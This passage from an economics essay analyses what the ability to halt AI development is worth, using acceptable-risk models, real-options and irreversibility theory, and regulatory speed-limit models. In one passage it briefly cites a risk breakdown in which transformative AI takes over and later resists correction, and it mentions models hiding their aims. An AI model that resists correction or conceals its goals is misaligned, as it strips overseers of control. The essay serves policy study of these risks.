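At the highest acceptable risk, the expected gain equals the expected loss. For example, a limit of 4.9 percent implies that *L* is 0.951/0.049, or about 19, times *B*. The table converts each of Jones's limits in this way, then prices the ability to stop using values that are not from Jones: *B* = 10, *p* = 0.1, *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5.

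| γ | Effect of AI | Highest risk worth accepting | *L* when *B* is 10 | Ability to stop, if development happens anyway | Ability to stop, if one could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Faster growth | 35% | 19 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Faster growth | 4.9% | 194 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 3 | Faster growth | 1.9% | 516 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 1.01 | Faster growth and longer lives | 57.2% | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Faster growth and longer lives | 29.0% | 24 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
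| 3 | Faster growth and longer lives | 26.5% | 28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

When γ is 2 and AI brings only growth, a planner who can refuse should not start even if halts always work, because a 5 percent risk would remain. The ability to stop is then worth 44 percent of the benefits of safe development if others will go ahead anyway, and nothing otherwise. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the same planner should start even without a way to stop.

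Longer lives make such a difference because the ceiling on how much money can improve welfare does not apply to them. A society near that ceiling still gains a great deal from a second century of life. By contrast, even infinite wealth raises the limit at γ = 2 only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent.

The low prices in the last three rows depend on halts being permanent. If a false warning only delayed a cure for cancer by a year, the loss would be far smaller than *B*, and the ability to stop would be worth more in every row.

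### The value of a year of life

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) reached much stricter limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compared a world without transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people, with a world in which such AI takes over major decisions and growth speeds up. Their preferred case assumes risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and AI-driven growth of 30 percent a year. In that case, a planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain to come eventually, AI would be worth developing only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

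The limit on immediate risk rises to 45 percent with risk aversion of 1 and falls to about 0.001 percent with risk aversion of 2. Jones's limits also fall as risk aversion increases, but by much less.

Much of the gap comes from different values for a year of life. Jones chose his welfare scale so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with American estimates. Growiec and Prettner instead give life a value of zero at a minimum level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at a risk aversion of 1.5, and about 47,000 years at a risk aversion of 2.

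Keeping their growth rates, discount rate and risk aversion of 1.5 but valuing a year of life at six years of consumption raises the highest acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their tiny limits are therefore weak evidence about how much risk people should accept. Their finding that the acceptable risk depends heavily on risk aversion is sound and agrees with Jones.

Growiec and Prettner also raise a problem that better estimates of risk aversion would not solve. They suspect that the few political leaders and company heads who will probably decide whether to deploy such AI are unusually willing to take existential risks. A leader whose own risk aversion is close to 1 would place little value on the ability to stop, though most citizens would value it highly.

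### Counting future people

In Jones's second model, concern for future generations can either lower or raise the highest acceptable risk. Jones gave the future more weight by lowering the discount rate, in a case where AI brings infinite wealth at once and γ is 2. The highest acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when AI did not lengthen lives, but rose from 30.4 to 91.2 percent when it did.

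In the first case, extinction would destroy a longer future, while the gain from wealth has an upper limit, so *L* grows faster than *B*. In the second, every later generation also lives longer if AI goes well, and a planner who hardly discounts the future counts all those extra years. In a simpler version from Jones, a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who does not discount the future at all should then accept a 50 percent risk of extinction.

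That result depends on the assumption that extra years for people who will live anyway can fully substitute for the existence of other people. It also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10 percent chance of extinction. Jones points out that many people consider extinction worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk and make the ability to stop more valuable.

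### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that people will develop AI whatever the risk and compares the danger with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to fight a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3 percent. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

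In his model, if nothing is spent on reducing the risk, there is a single 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Unlimited spending could halve that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would cut it by a quarter, and each additional dollar reduces it by less than the last. The planner spends until another dollar would add as much welfare through consumption as through lower risk.

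On these figures the best amount is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. The result moves a good deal with the inputs:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
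| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The planner also values one future generation | 29.5% |

The baseline counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation the same size as the present population nearly doubles the best amount to spend. Concern for the future can only increase spending in this model, because it leaves out the possibility that reducing the risk also means giving up AI's benefits.

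Jones also drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws. It was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a government should spend on any particular measure, because it depends on draws in which spending works well.

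Such money could buy an ability to stop, and the formula gives a rough price for it. With *d* and *q* both at 0.5, the ability to stop would remove a quarter of Jones's 1 percent risk. At $10 million a life, this reduction is worth $25,000 a person, or 29 percent of one year's GDP per head.

The expected cost of false halts must be subtracted from that sum. With *f* at 0.1, there is about a 5 percent chance of losing the benefits of safe AI. If *L* is 19 times *B*, as in the case with γ at 2 and no gain in life expectancy, those benefits are worth about $515,000 a person and the expected cost of false halts is about $25,500. The ability to stop would then be worth nothing. Cutting *f* to 0.02 would lower that cost to about $5,100 and leave a net value of about $20,000 a person. When the risk is as low as 1 percent, much of the money for an ability to stop should go into better warnings.

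### How little is known about the inputs

Estimates of *p* vary widely. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, put the median estimate of existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the probability of doom from AI that range from under 0.01 percent, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to more than 95 percent, for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI. In the numerical example, the ability to stop is worthless at the low end of that range and worth more than twice *B* at the high end if development will happen anyway.

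Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four questions: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals conflict with human interests from the start and, if they do not, whether it later goes wrong and resists correction. If the chance of a yes to each is 50 percent, the chance of doom is about 19 percent. They know of no expert estimates for the individual questions. Such estimates would help to price an ability to stop, because a halt before transformative AI arrives prevents harms that a halt after it takes over cannot.

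The effect of spending is equally uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe, and relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments for the numbers in his own model. The models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner do not include warnings or halts that can fail, so they cannot inform estimates of *d*, *f* or *q*. Tests could narrow the estimates of those three, though not of *L*. A government could rehearse a halt and check its warning system against models with known faults, but both exercises might miss what a stronger model would do. A separate difficulty is that an expected value may be meaningless when the probabilities are unknown and the loss may have no limit.

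People may also value the ability to stop less than these calculations suggest. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so weakens their incentive to prevent it. At a 3 percent discount rate, $100 in twenty years is worth about $55 today. Adding a 2 percent annual risk of extinction lowers that to about $37.

In the formula, this effect lowers the price only for dangers that a halt cannot remove. A 30 percent chance that a war or a pandemic kills everyone first would shrink both *B* and *L* by 30 percent, lowering the value of the ability to stop from 2.05 to about 1.44. A higher chance of a danger that the halt could prevent raises the price instead, if development will happen anyway. People who think an AI catastrophe is unavoidable will therefore see little point in paying for a way to stop it.

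## Investment thresholds, and the cost of stopping too soon

The price formula in the previous section assumed one warning and one decision. In practice, anyone able to halt AI development would have to decide repeatedly as estimates of the benefits and dangers change. Investment theory has a model for such decisions, which shows how strong the case for an irreversible step must be before anyone should take it. The model applies to a permanent halt as well as to a training run.

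### How far above cost to wait

Suppose a firm can build a factory at any time for a fixed, unrecoverable cost *I*. The factory's value *V* changes by a random percentage from moment to moment, so the firm knows what the factory would be worth today but not what it will be worth next year. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when such a firm should build, letting the cost vary too. Largely through Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, the fixed-cost version became the standard model of real options (options on projects rather than shares).

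The ordinary rule is to build as soon as *V* exceeds *I*. In the model, the firm should wait until *V* reaches a higher threshold:

V∗ = β/(β − 1) × *I*.

Here β is not a discount factor, as it was in Traeger's examples, but the root greater than 1 of the quadratic equation

½σ²β(β − 1) + (*r* − *y*)β − *r* = 0.

The volatility σ measures how widely the value swings in a year, and *r* is the interest rate. The payout rate *y* is a finished factory's yearly income as a share of its value. The firm gives up this income while it waits. If *r* and *y* are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, the equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2. The positive root is 2, so the threshold is twice the cost.

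| Volatility | Payout rate | β | Threshold V∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3.37 | 1.4 × *I* |
| 20% | 4% | 2 | 2 × *I* |
| 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.7 × *I* |
| 20% | 2% | 1.41 | 3.4 × *I* |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.4 × *I* |

McDonald and Siegel also found, in simulations, that waiting until benefits are twice the costs is right for reasonable values of the inputs.

The formula balances the larger profit from a higher threshold against the longer wait and the chance that the value never reaches it. A dollar due when the value first reaches V∗ is worth (V/V∗)^β dollars today. Suppose the factory costs $100 and is now worth $100, with β equal to 2. A firm that waits for a value of $200 will make $100, which is worth 100 × (100/200)², or $25, today. Waiting for $150 or $300 is worth only about $22, and building at once is worth nothing.

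These multiples do not apply directly to AI. In the model, *V* can fall towards zero but never below it, so the most the firm can lose is what it paid. A dangerous training run could do harm far beyond its cost, which would make a threshold of twice the training budget much too low. The model does show that greater uncertainty calls for a stronger case before an irreversible step, and that waiting is less attractive when it means giving up more income.

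A permanent halt is also irreversible. If the AI benefits people gave up and the harm they prevented behaved like the cost and value of the investment in the model, a government should wait to halt for good until the expected harm exceeded the expected benefits by some margin, in case the danger turned out to be smaller than it looked.

### Suspending, restarting and abandoning

Many projects can stop and start again. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm deciding when to enter and leave a market while the price of its product moves at random. Entering gives the firm the option to leave, and leaving gives it the option to re-enter, so each decision depends on the other. The optimal policy is to enter when the price rises to one threshold and leave when it falls to a second, lower one.

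Suppose a firm spends 1 a year on running costs and sells one unit a year. The price has no upward or downward trend, its volatility is 20 percent and the interest rate is 4 percent. If the firm stops, it has to pay the starting cost again to resume. Solving Dixit's model for four cases gives these triggers:

| Cost of starting | Cost of stopping | Start when the price rises to | Stop when the price falls to |
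|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.95 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.15 | 0.48 |

In the third case, an ordinary calculation would have the firm start at a price of 1.20, which covers running costs and interest on the starting cost, and stop at 1.00. In the model, the firm waits to start until the price rises to 1.95, and waits to stop until it falls to 0.65. At a price of 1.5, an idle firm should therefore stay idle and an active firm should keep operating. Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. Even a starting cost of three months' running expenses creates a wide gap between the two thresholds, which agrees with Dixit's finding that small sunk costs matter. A later article, *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit 1992), uses the same reasoning to explain why firms stay in business through long periods of losses.

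For AI, the same evidence could justify both refusing to start a new kind of training and continuing training already under way. Even if nobody would choose to begin AI development today, that would not be enough to show that it should stop. As the last row of the table shows, a cost of stopping also raises the starting trigger, because a project that is expensive to leave has to look better at the outset. Data centres already built are one source of such costs.

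A halt should come sooner if it is easy to end. Cutting the cost of restarting from 5 to 0.25 raises the stopping trigger from 0.65 to 0.83, because the firm loses less if it stops by mistake. A halt resembles a suspension if research teams stay together and the rules for resuming are clear, but it is closer to abandonment if the teams disperse or nobody knows how to get permission to resume. People who want a halt to be usable therefore have a reason to take seriously the fear that it would be permanent.

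The comparison is limited because Dixit's active firm loses a little each year while the price is low and can leave at any time. If each further month of AI development carries a risk of catastrophe, continuing can destroy the option to stop, so the stopping trigger should be higher than his model implies.

### Artificial general intelligence as an investment

Progress in AI has seldom been as smooth as the price movements in these models. In 1973 the Lighthill report in Britain concluded that the field had not had the major impact its researchers promised, and funding fell. A boom in expert systems, programs built from rules supplied by specialists, ended in the late 1980s when the systems proved too expensive. Breakthroughs in deep learning started a new boom in about 2006.

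In *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, Gries and Naudé (2022) built a real options model with sudden jumps of this kind. A firm or government agency pays a constant research cost while it tries to develop artificial general intelligence, which they describe as a potential superintelligence. At any moment it can launch what it has, continue research or give up. Breakthroughs raise the profit a launch would bring, and backlashes reduce it. After the launch, profits continue to jump with changes in markets and regulation.

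The firm launches when the potential profit reaches a threshold that contains the familiar factor β/(β − 1). More frequent or larger jumps, whether during research or after the launch, can bring the launch forward or delay it. They bring it forward if upward jumps sufficiently outweigh downward ones and some further technical conditions hold. If commercial prospects are good enough, a firm may launch an imperfect prototype that could still have safety risks, because selling has become more attractive than further research.

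Gries and Naudé conclude that the investment would be too slow and expensive for most private entrepreneurs, leaving it to governments and a few very large companies. They see this as an advantage because a few developers could coordinate more easily to avoid a race. Governments could also threaten to cut firms' profits after launch, to make them wait until their systems were good enough.

The paper's formulas do not establish that conclusion, because the paper does not estimate costs or the size and frequency of jumps. The threshold also includes all past research spending, with interest. At 4 percent interest, that total is about 12 years' worth of research costs after 10 years and about 31 years' worth after 20, and the required profit rises with it. But a firm can't recover that money by refusing to launch, so past spending should not affect the decision.

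The prediction that few developers would reach the frontier has held up well, but having so few has not made coordination easy. The model includes the developer's profits but leaves out harm to others and rivals who might launch first. It is more useful for showing how a developer might decide to stop testing and start selling than when society should want the developer to do so.

### When a policy is the irreversible step

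Environmental economists in the 1970s treated development as irreversible and preservation as the choice that kept options open. But environmental policies can also impose costs that nobody can recover. A power station that installs equipment to clean its exhaust gases cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless.

Pindyck compared these two kinds of irreversibility in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998; journal version 2000). A policy's sunk costs are a reason to wait, while the lasting damage that early action prevents, which he calls a "sunk benefit", is a reason to act sooner. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis is too favourable to the policy if it leaves out the first consideration, and too unfavourable if it leaves out the second.

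In his numerical example, factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated stock disappears naturally each year. Each ton in the stock does $20 of damage a year, and this figure varies randomly, with a volatility of 20 percent. Ending the emissions permanently costs $2 billion. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the benefits are worth $2.5 billion, so the policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $500 million. But the option to adopt it later is worth $780 million, so waiting is better.

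Without uncertainty, the policy would be worth adopting once the damage reached $16 a ton. At a volatility of 20 percent, the threshold is $32, and at 40 percent it is about $60. These are 2 and 3.7 times the $16 threshold, the same multiples as in the investment model, because the policy is treated as an investment. If the pollutant never disappeared, the threshold at 20 percent volatility would fall to about $21. In this model, longer-lasting damage is therefore a reason to act earlier, while greater uncertainty is always a reason to wait.

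Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to a future path of lower emissions, while a short delay adds only that period's emissions. Making the cuts gradually does not change the result, because each cut is itself permanent. Similarly, slowing AI development in small steps avoids such a commitment only if people can reverse the steps.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. The model assumes that a month's delay does only a month's damage, but a single month of AI development might include an irreversible step. It also treats every cost of the policy as sunk, which Pindyck concedes "may be extreme". Much of the cost of a halt ends when the halt does, although lost time and a lost lead may be unrecoverable.

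The effect of uncertainty also depends on the model. When Pindyck instead let the amount of pollution vary at random, with no natural decay, more uncertainty again raised the threshold for acting. Saphores and Carr studied the same conflict between lasting pollution and sunk investment, also under environmental uncertainty, and found that society should cut emissions immediately when that uncertainty is large enough. Uncertainty alone therefore does not determine whether a government should halt AI development or wait.

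### When expecting to learn calls for less caution

Someone can be very unsure about AI and still expect to learn little in the next year. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined how the prospect of learning affects decisions when both pollution and pollution controls are hard to reverse. It may be a reason to pollute less today, in case the damage proves serious, or to spend less on equipment that might prove unnecessary. According to Pindyck, an earlier model of Kolstad's showed that faster learning lowered initial emissions if the controls had no sunk cost, but could raise or lower them if part of the cost was sunk.

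Suppose there is an even chance that a technology is dangerous and will do 10 units of harm. A rule adopted now would certainly prevent the harm, at an unrecoverable cost of 4 units. If no one will learn anything more, the government should adopt the rule, because 4 is less than the expected harm of 5.

Now suppose the government will find out whether the technology is dangerous before the harm occurs, and a rule adopted at that point would still always work. Waiting then costs only 2 on average, since the government pays for the rule only half the time. Because the government expects to learn about the danger in time, the better choice changes from acting now to waiting.

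If a late rule works only with probability *q*, waiting costs 2 + 5(1 − *q*) on average. This is less than the cost of acting now, which is 4, only when *q* is above 0.6. If *q* is lower, the government should act now even though it expects to learn the truth. If it could recover half the cost of an early rule by repealing it when the technology proved safe, acting now would cost 3, and waiting would be better only with *q* above 0.8. Reversible rules are therefore easier to justify early. Pindyck reports that Kolstad similarly found temporary limits on emissions to be better than permanent ones.

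Larry Epstein had given a general test in 1980 for whether the prospect of better information calls for more or less of an activity today, such as emissions. Let *x* be the amount of that activity. The test depends on how much one extra unit of *x* today would add to, or subtract from, the best result available later, under each belief the planner might then hold. Better information spreads those beliefs out. If the marginal effect is a concave function of the beliefs, its average is lower when they are more spread out, so better information calls for the same *x* or less; if it is convex, better information calls for the same *x* or more.

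Many problems meet neither of Epstein's conditions. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not, and derived another condition under which learning does call for more caution. In a working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical model of warming and found that, for most input values, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less now. Many economists advising on climate policy had assumed the opposite.

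In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defend the older view. They point out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the irreversibility effect may still hold when one of them is not met. They also argue that economists have sometimes misjudged which choice keeps options open. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm must fix its stock of machines before it learns the price of its product and can adjust only its workforce afterwards. A small stock gives the firm the widest range of output later if workers can easily replace machines, but a large stock does if they cannot. Doing less today is therefore not always the more flexible choice, and for AI, spending heavily now on tests and monitoring might be more flexible.

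Narain and colleagues accept that the effect fails in another of Epstein's examples, but they regard it as a special case that probably has little practical importance. In this example, a saver will learn the return on savings before deciding how much to save next. Saving more now keeps more choices open, but people who strongly prefer steady consumption save less when they expect to learn, because they will be able to manage their later budget better.

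It may matter more than they suggest. With the standard welfare formula, the effect fails in this example whenever risk aversion is above 1, and Jones used values of 2 and 3 to estimate how much AI risk to accept. The original result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry still holds for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to allow a particular training run, but it is less secure for decisions about how fast AI development as a whole should go.

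*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, gives a more practical condition for the effect, which holds if information is worth more to a planner who has kept more flexibility. Early caution about AI meets this condition if it leaves people better able to act on what they learn, but a halt that drove development into secret laboratories would not meet it.

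### The case for waiting to pass AI laws

Opponents of early AI regulation use the same theory. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) argued that regulators hold a "regulatory real option", meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. When they value a new rule, they should therefore account for the flexibility they give up by adopting it. When technology moves faster than the law, he thinks the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

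Rinehart also denies that waiting leaves AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, alongside consumer protection law, product recall powers and court cases. He admits uncertainty about future rules burdens companies, which is why some of them ask for federal laws. But he thinks badly designed state laws, passed in a hurry to give companies certainty, could leave everyone worse off.

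This is a good argument about harms that courts can compensate and legislators can correct. If a hiring program discriminates against some applicants, a government that waits a year can still ban the practice, and it will know better what to ban. A detailed law written for last year's systems may make companies spend money on compliance that helps no one, which is a sunk cost of the kind Pindyck described.

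The argument is much weaker when the harm is irreversible, because it counts the flexibility lost to a law but not to an accident. Rinehart's answer to people who fear extinction is that "detection is more important than prevention". But in the price formula, even perfect detection is worth nothing if a halt cannot work.

His regulatory option also requires a regulator who can act later. The powers he lists, such as product recalls, might not stop a training run inside a company, and according to *Pacing the Frontier*, the tools for slowing all frontier AI development were missing.

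In the example above, suppose that a late rule had only a 30 percent chance of working. The government should then adopt the rule now, at a cost of 4. If better monitoring and legal powers raised that chance to 90 percent, the government could wait, at an average cost of 2.5, so it should be willing to pay up to 1.5 for those preparations. Opponents of early regulation therefore have a reason to support building an ability to halt AI development, because the case for waiting is much weaker without it. The preparations are partly a sunk cost and may require their own law, but that law would not have to restrict any training until the government used it.

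Rivals complicate the argument on both sides, because a government that waits for evidence may find that someone else has taken the irreversible step.

### The industrial revolution as an objection

Critics of delay object that a rule of keeping options open would have held back almost every large change in history. All actions are irreversible to some extent, and large changes are usually harder to reverse than small ones. A government that followed the rule in the eighteenth century might have delayed the industrial revolution, and with it the end of much poverty and early death.

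One reply is that delaying industrialization would have taught people very little. Nobody in 1760 had a research programme that could have predicted its effects, and most of what later generations learned about factories came from building them. The case for delaying AI is stronger only if researchers can use the time to learn something important, such as how to test whether a model is hiding its aims.

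Another reply is that a good outcome does not prove the original decision was sound. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still taken a foolish risk. This is fair, but it doesn't show that caution would have been right in 1760. That depends on the dangers people could reasonably have expected and on what they would have lost by delaying.

Those costs can be large. Some advocates of delay say that a slightly better chance of a very good future matters far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Suppose a ten-year delay raises that chance from 50 to 52 percent and any other future is worth nothing. The delay is then worthwhile only if people discount the future by less than about 0.4 percent a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the delay would have to raise the chance to about 74 percent. Advocates who give later generations nearly the same weight as their own can accept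 a rate below 0.4 percent, but most economic models of investment use much higher rates.

The objection is weaker against having the ability to halt AI development than against actually halting it. An eighteenth-century government able to stop the spread of steam engines could have let them spread while it watched for trouble. The power would have done harm only if the government had used it without good reason, perhaps to protect weavers or landowners from competition. For AI, the equivalent danger is that officials would halt development on weak evidence or to benefit favoured companies.

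## When danger is learned by developing

In the basic option models, information arrives while a government waits. But people can learn some of what they need to know about AI only by building stronger models or deploying them, and a full stop prevents both. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the risks are real but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". If he is even partly right, the best policy may be to advance slowly while keeping the power to stop.

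### A small first step

Suppose a technology is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Full development brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and an irreversible loss of 20 if it is dangerous, so developing it at once has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 20, or −5. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, it should refuse development and get zero.

Now suppose the government can develop a tenth of the technology first, for a gain of 1 or a loss of 2, and will know within a year whether the technology is safe. The government completes the other nine tenths only if it is. The first step alone is worth −0.5. With next year's amounts multiplied by 0.95, as before, the whole plan is worth −0.5 + 0.95 × ½ × 9, or about 3.8.

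The plan depends on being able to stop. If a halt after the first step works with probability *q*, the plan is worth 3.8 − 8.55 × (1 − *q*), which is better than refusing only when *q* is above about 0.56. A reliable ability to stop partway is therefore worth up to 3.8 even to a government that could refuse at the outset. If the government could learn the same facts by waiting, it would need only the power to refuse.

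Waiting is a better way to learn about danger than developing, if it reveals as much. A year of research with no development would be worth 0.95 × ½ × 10, or about 4.8, if the research always gave the right answer. To match the small step, the research would have to expose about 90 percent of dangers.

A halt to training would end only some learning by doing. People would keep using existing models and discovering their faults, but they would learn nothing from stronger ones.

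### What a speed limit is

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. People learn by doing as they scale a technology up, through development or deployment, which risks an irreversible mistake. They learn by waiting as time passes with the scale unchanged, which delays the benefits.

The model describes progress by two numbers, the level of the technology and the date. People know more as the level rises and time passes. But a developer who has moved fast and one who has waited know different things, and neither necessarily knows more. Even if they pooled their knowledge, they could miss a danger, because some side effects appear only after a technology has operated at a high level for long enough.

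In this model, the level can never fall. A halt keeps it where it is, which prevents further harm but does not undo what the technology already does.

A firm chooses the level, and a regulator tries to influence that choice. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. The firm is more willing than society to take risks because it cares less about the harm or gains more than its share of the benefits. It knows at least as much as the regulator.

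An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the level at each date. The firm pays a prohibitive penalty if it exceeds the cap and nothing otherwise. The regulator finds the cap by working out what path it would choose if it ran the development itself, using only its own information. The cap can rise after good news and may stay where it is after bad news. In the example above, the cap would be one tenth in the first year. It would then rise to full development if the technology proved safe and stay at one tenth if it did not.

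### What the two theorems prove

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that, even in the worst case, society does at least as well on average under the speed limit as it would if the regulator steered the technology itself. This holds whatever extra information the firm has and however strong its appetite for risk. No other system of taxes, subsidies or limits can guarantee a better average outcome.

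The proof has two parts. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator's own best path. If the firm does know more, it can use that knowledge only to go slower than the cap, and a firm more willing to take risks than society will hold back only when society would also want it to.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the policy. It also assumes that the technology has a finite number of levels. The speed limit is then the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and is time-consistent. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would be at least as good in every case and better in some. Without this property, a firm might speed up or hold back to influence what the regulator does next, and the regulator might lose its reason to follow through as the technology advances.

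This makes the speed limit credible in the sense that the regulator will want to enforce it. The theorems assume that the regulator can, which means setting the stopping probability in the earlier price formula at 1. They also include only one firm and no foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

### Why restraint today makes a later halt worth more

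They write that restraint today delivers "the option value of halting tomorrow". Because the level of development can never fall, a later halt avoids only the losses from technology not yet developed. In the example, a government that starts with a tenth of the technology and finds it dangerous avoids 18 of the 20 units of loss by halting. One that starts with half avoids only 10, and its plan is worth about −0.1, slightly less than refusing altogether. A government that develops everything at once has nothing left to halt. This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value, applied to the size of each step as well as its timing.

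Going slowly gives people time to make a technology safer as well as to learn about its dangers. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become beneficial, for instance through safety research or new laws, as long as this is no easier at higher levels.

They think the pause proposed in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from further scaling and it did no significant harm. But they were writing in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If Amodei is right that current models offer far more to study than those of 2023, learning by waiting has also become more valuable.

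### The earlier tax and quota

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) presents an earlier model in which firms learn mainly by doing. It starts with the case where the regulator learns nothing. The policy with the best guarantee is a fixed tax for taking part, combined with a hard quota on development. The firm pays no extra tax for developing further, up to the quota, so the tax does not distort its response to bad news. It must stop at the quota, however confident it has become.

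The quota guards against a problem called weak optimism, in which a firm is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. This is a natural danger when disasters are rare and large, because each month without one makes the firm more confident. Without a hard quota, the expected harm in the worst case can be unlimited, even if the firm pays a steady tax on each unit of development.

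If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota as its beliefs change. The 2026 speed limit extends this moving quota to cases where learning comes from the passage of time as well as from development. It drops the fixed tax because the later model, unlike the earlier one, gives no weight to revenue.

### Gradual adoption and the effect of faster growth

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn about danger only by waiting. Each sector of its model economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which would do damage in every sector using it, in proportion to how capable the technology had become. Some of those sectors would then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to withdraw chatbots that turned out to harm learning.

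The timing of a disaster does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so each year without one lowers the chance that the technology is dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, that chance starts at 20 percent, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. The chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Sectors should adopt the technology one after another, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

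Faster improvement can call for slower adoption because it increases the damage to a sector that cannot switch back. Adopting a year early gains one year of extra output, but the damage to a stuck sector lasts forever and grows with the technology. At their discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about 71 times its first year's amount. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the multiple is 500. The faster technology also becomes useful sooner, so by their formula the first sectors should adopt it after about 9 years instead of 18. But the sectors with the most to lose should wait longer.

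This result holds only when the damage is larger than the technology's output; when the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. In the example, the higher growth rate is also very close to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the same formula gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one. Faster growth increases the loss from an irreversible mistake, but it does not always justify a longer delay.

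In this model, capabilities grow at the same rate whether or not anyone uses them. The model therefore supports slow deployment, but it offers little evidence about a halt to training, which would stop both the benefits and the potential damage from growing.

### When using AI is the way to learn

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) contrasted learning by doing with "lab learning", which needs no adoption. In his model, a planner chooses how much of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. With learning by doing, the chance of detecting a harmful AI in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

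Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. Let the discount factor be 0.95, and let a laboratory detect half of all harmful systems. Gans's model then gives these shares for the first period:

| How people learn | Can they reverse adoption? | 30% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm | 40% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% | 0% |
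| By doing | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| By doing | No | 59% | 46% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 35 percent chance of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would not adopt AI. A planner who learns by doing and can reverse course should adopt it everywhere, because that is the quickest way to learn whether AI is harmful. If adoption is irreversible, the planner should stop at a little under half of full adoption. At 30 percent, the possibility of learning makes a planner who cannot reverse course more cautious, because full adoption would leave no way to use what people learn.

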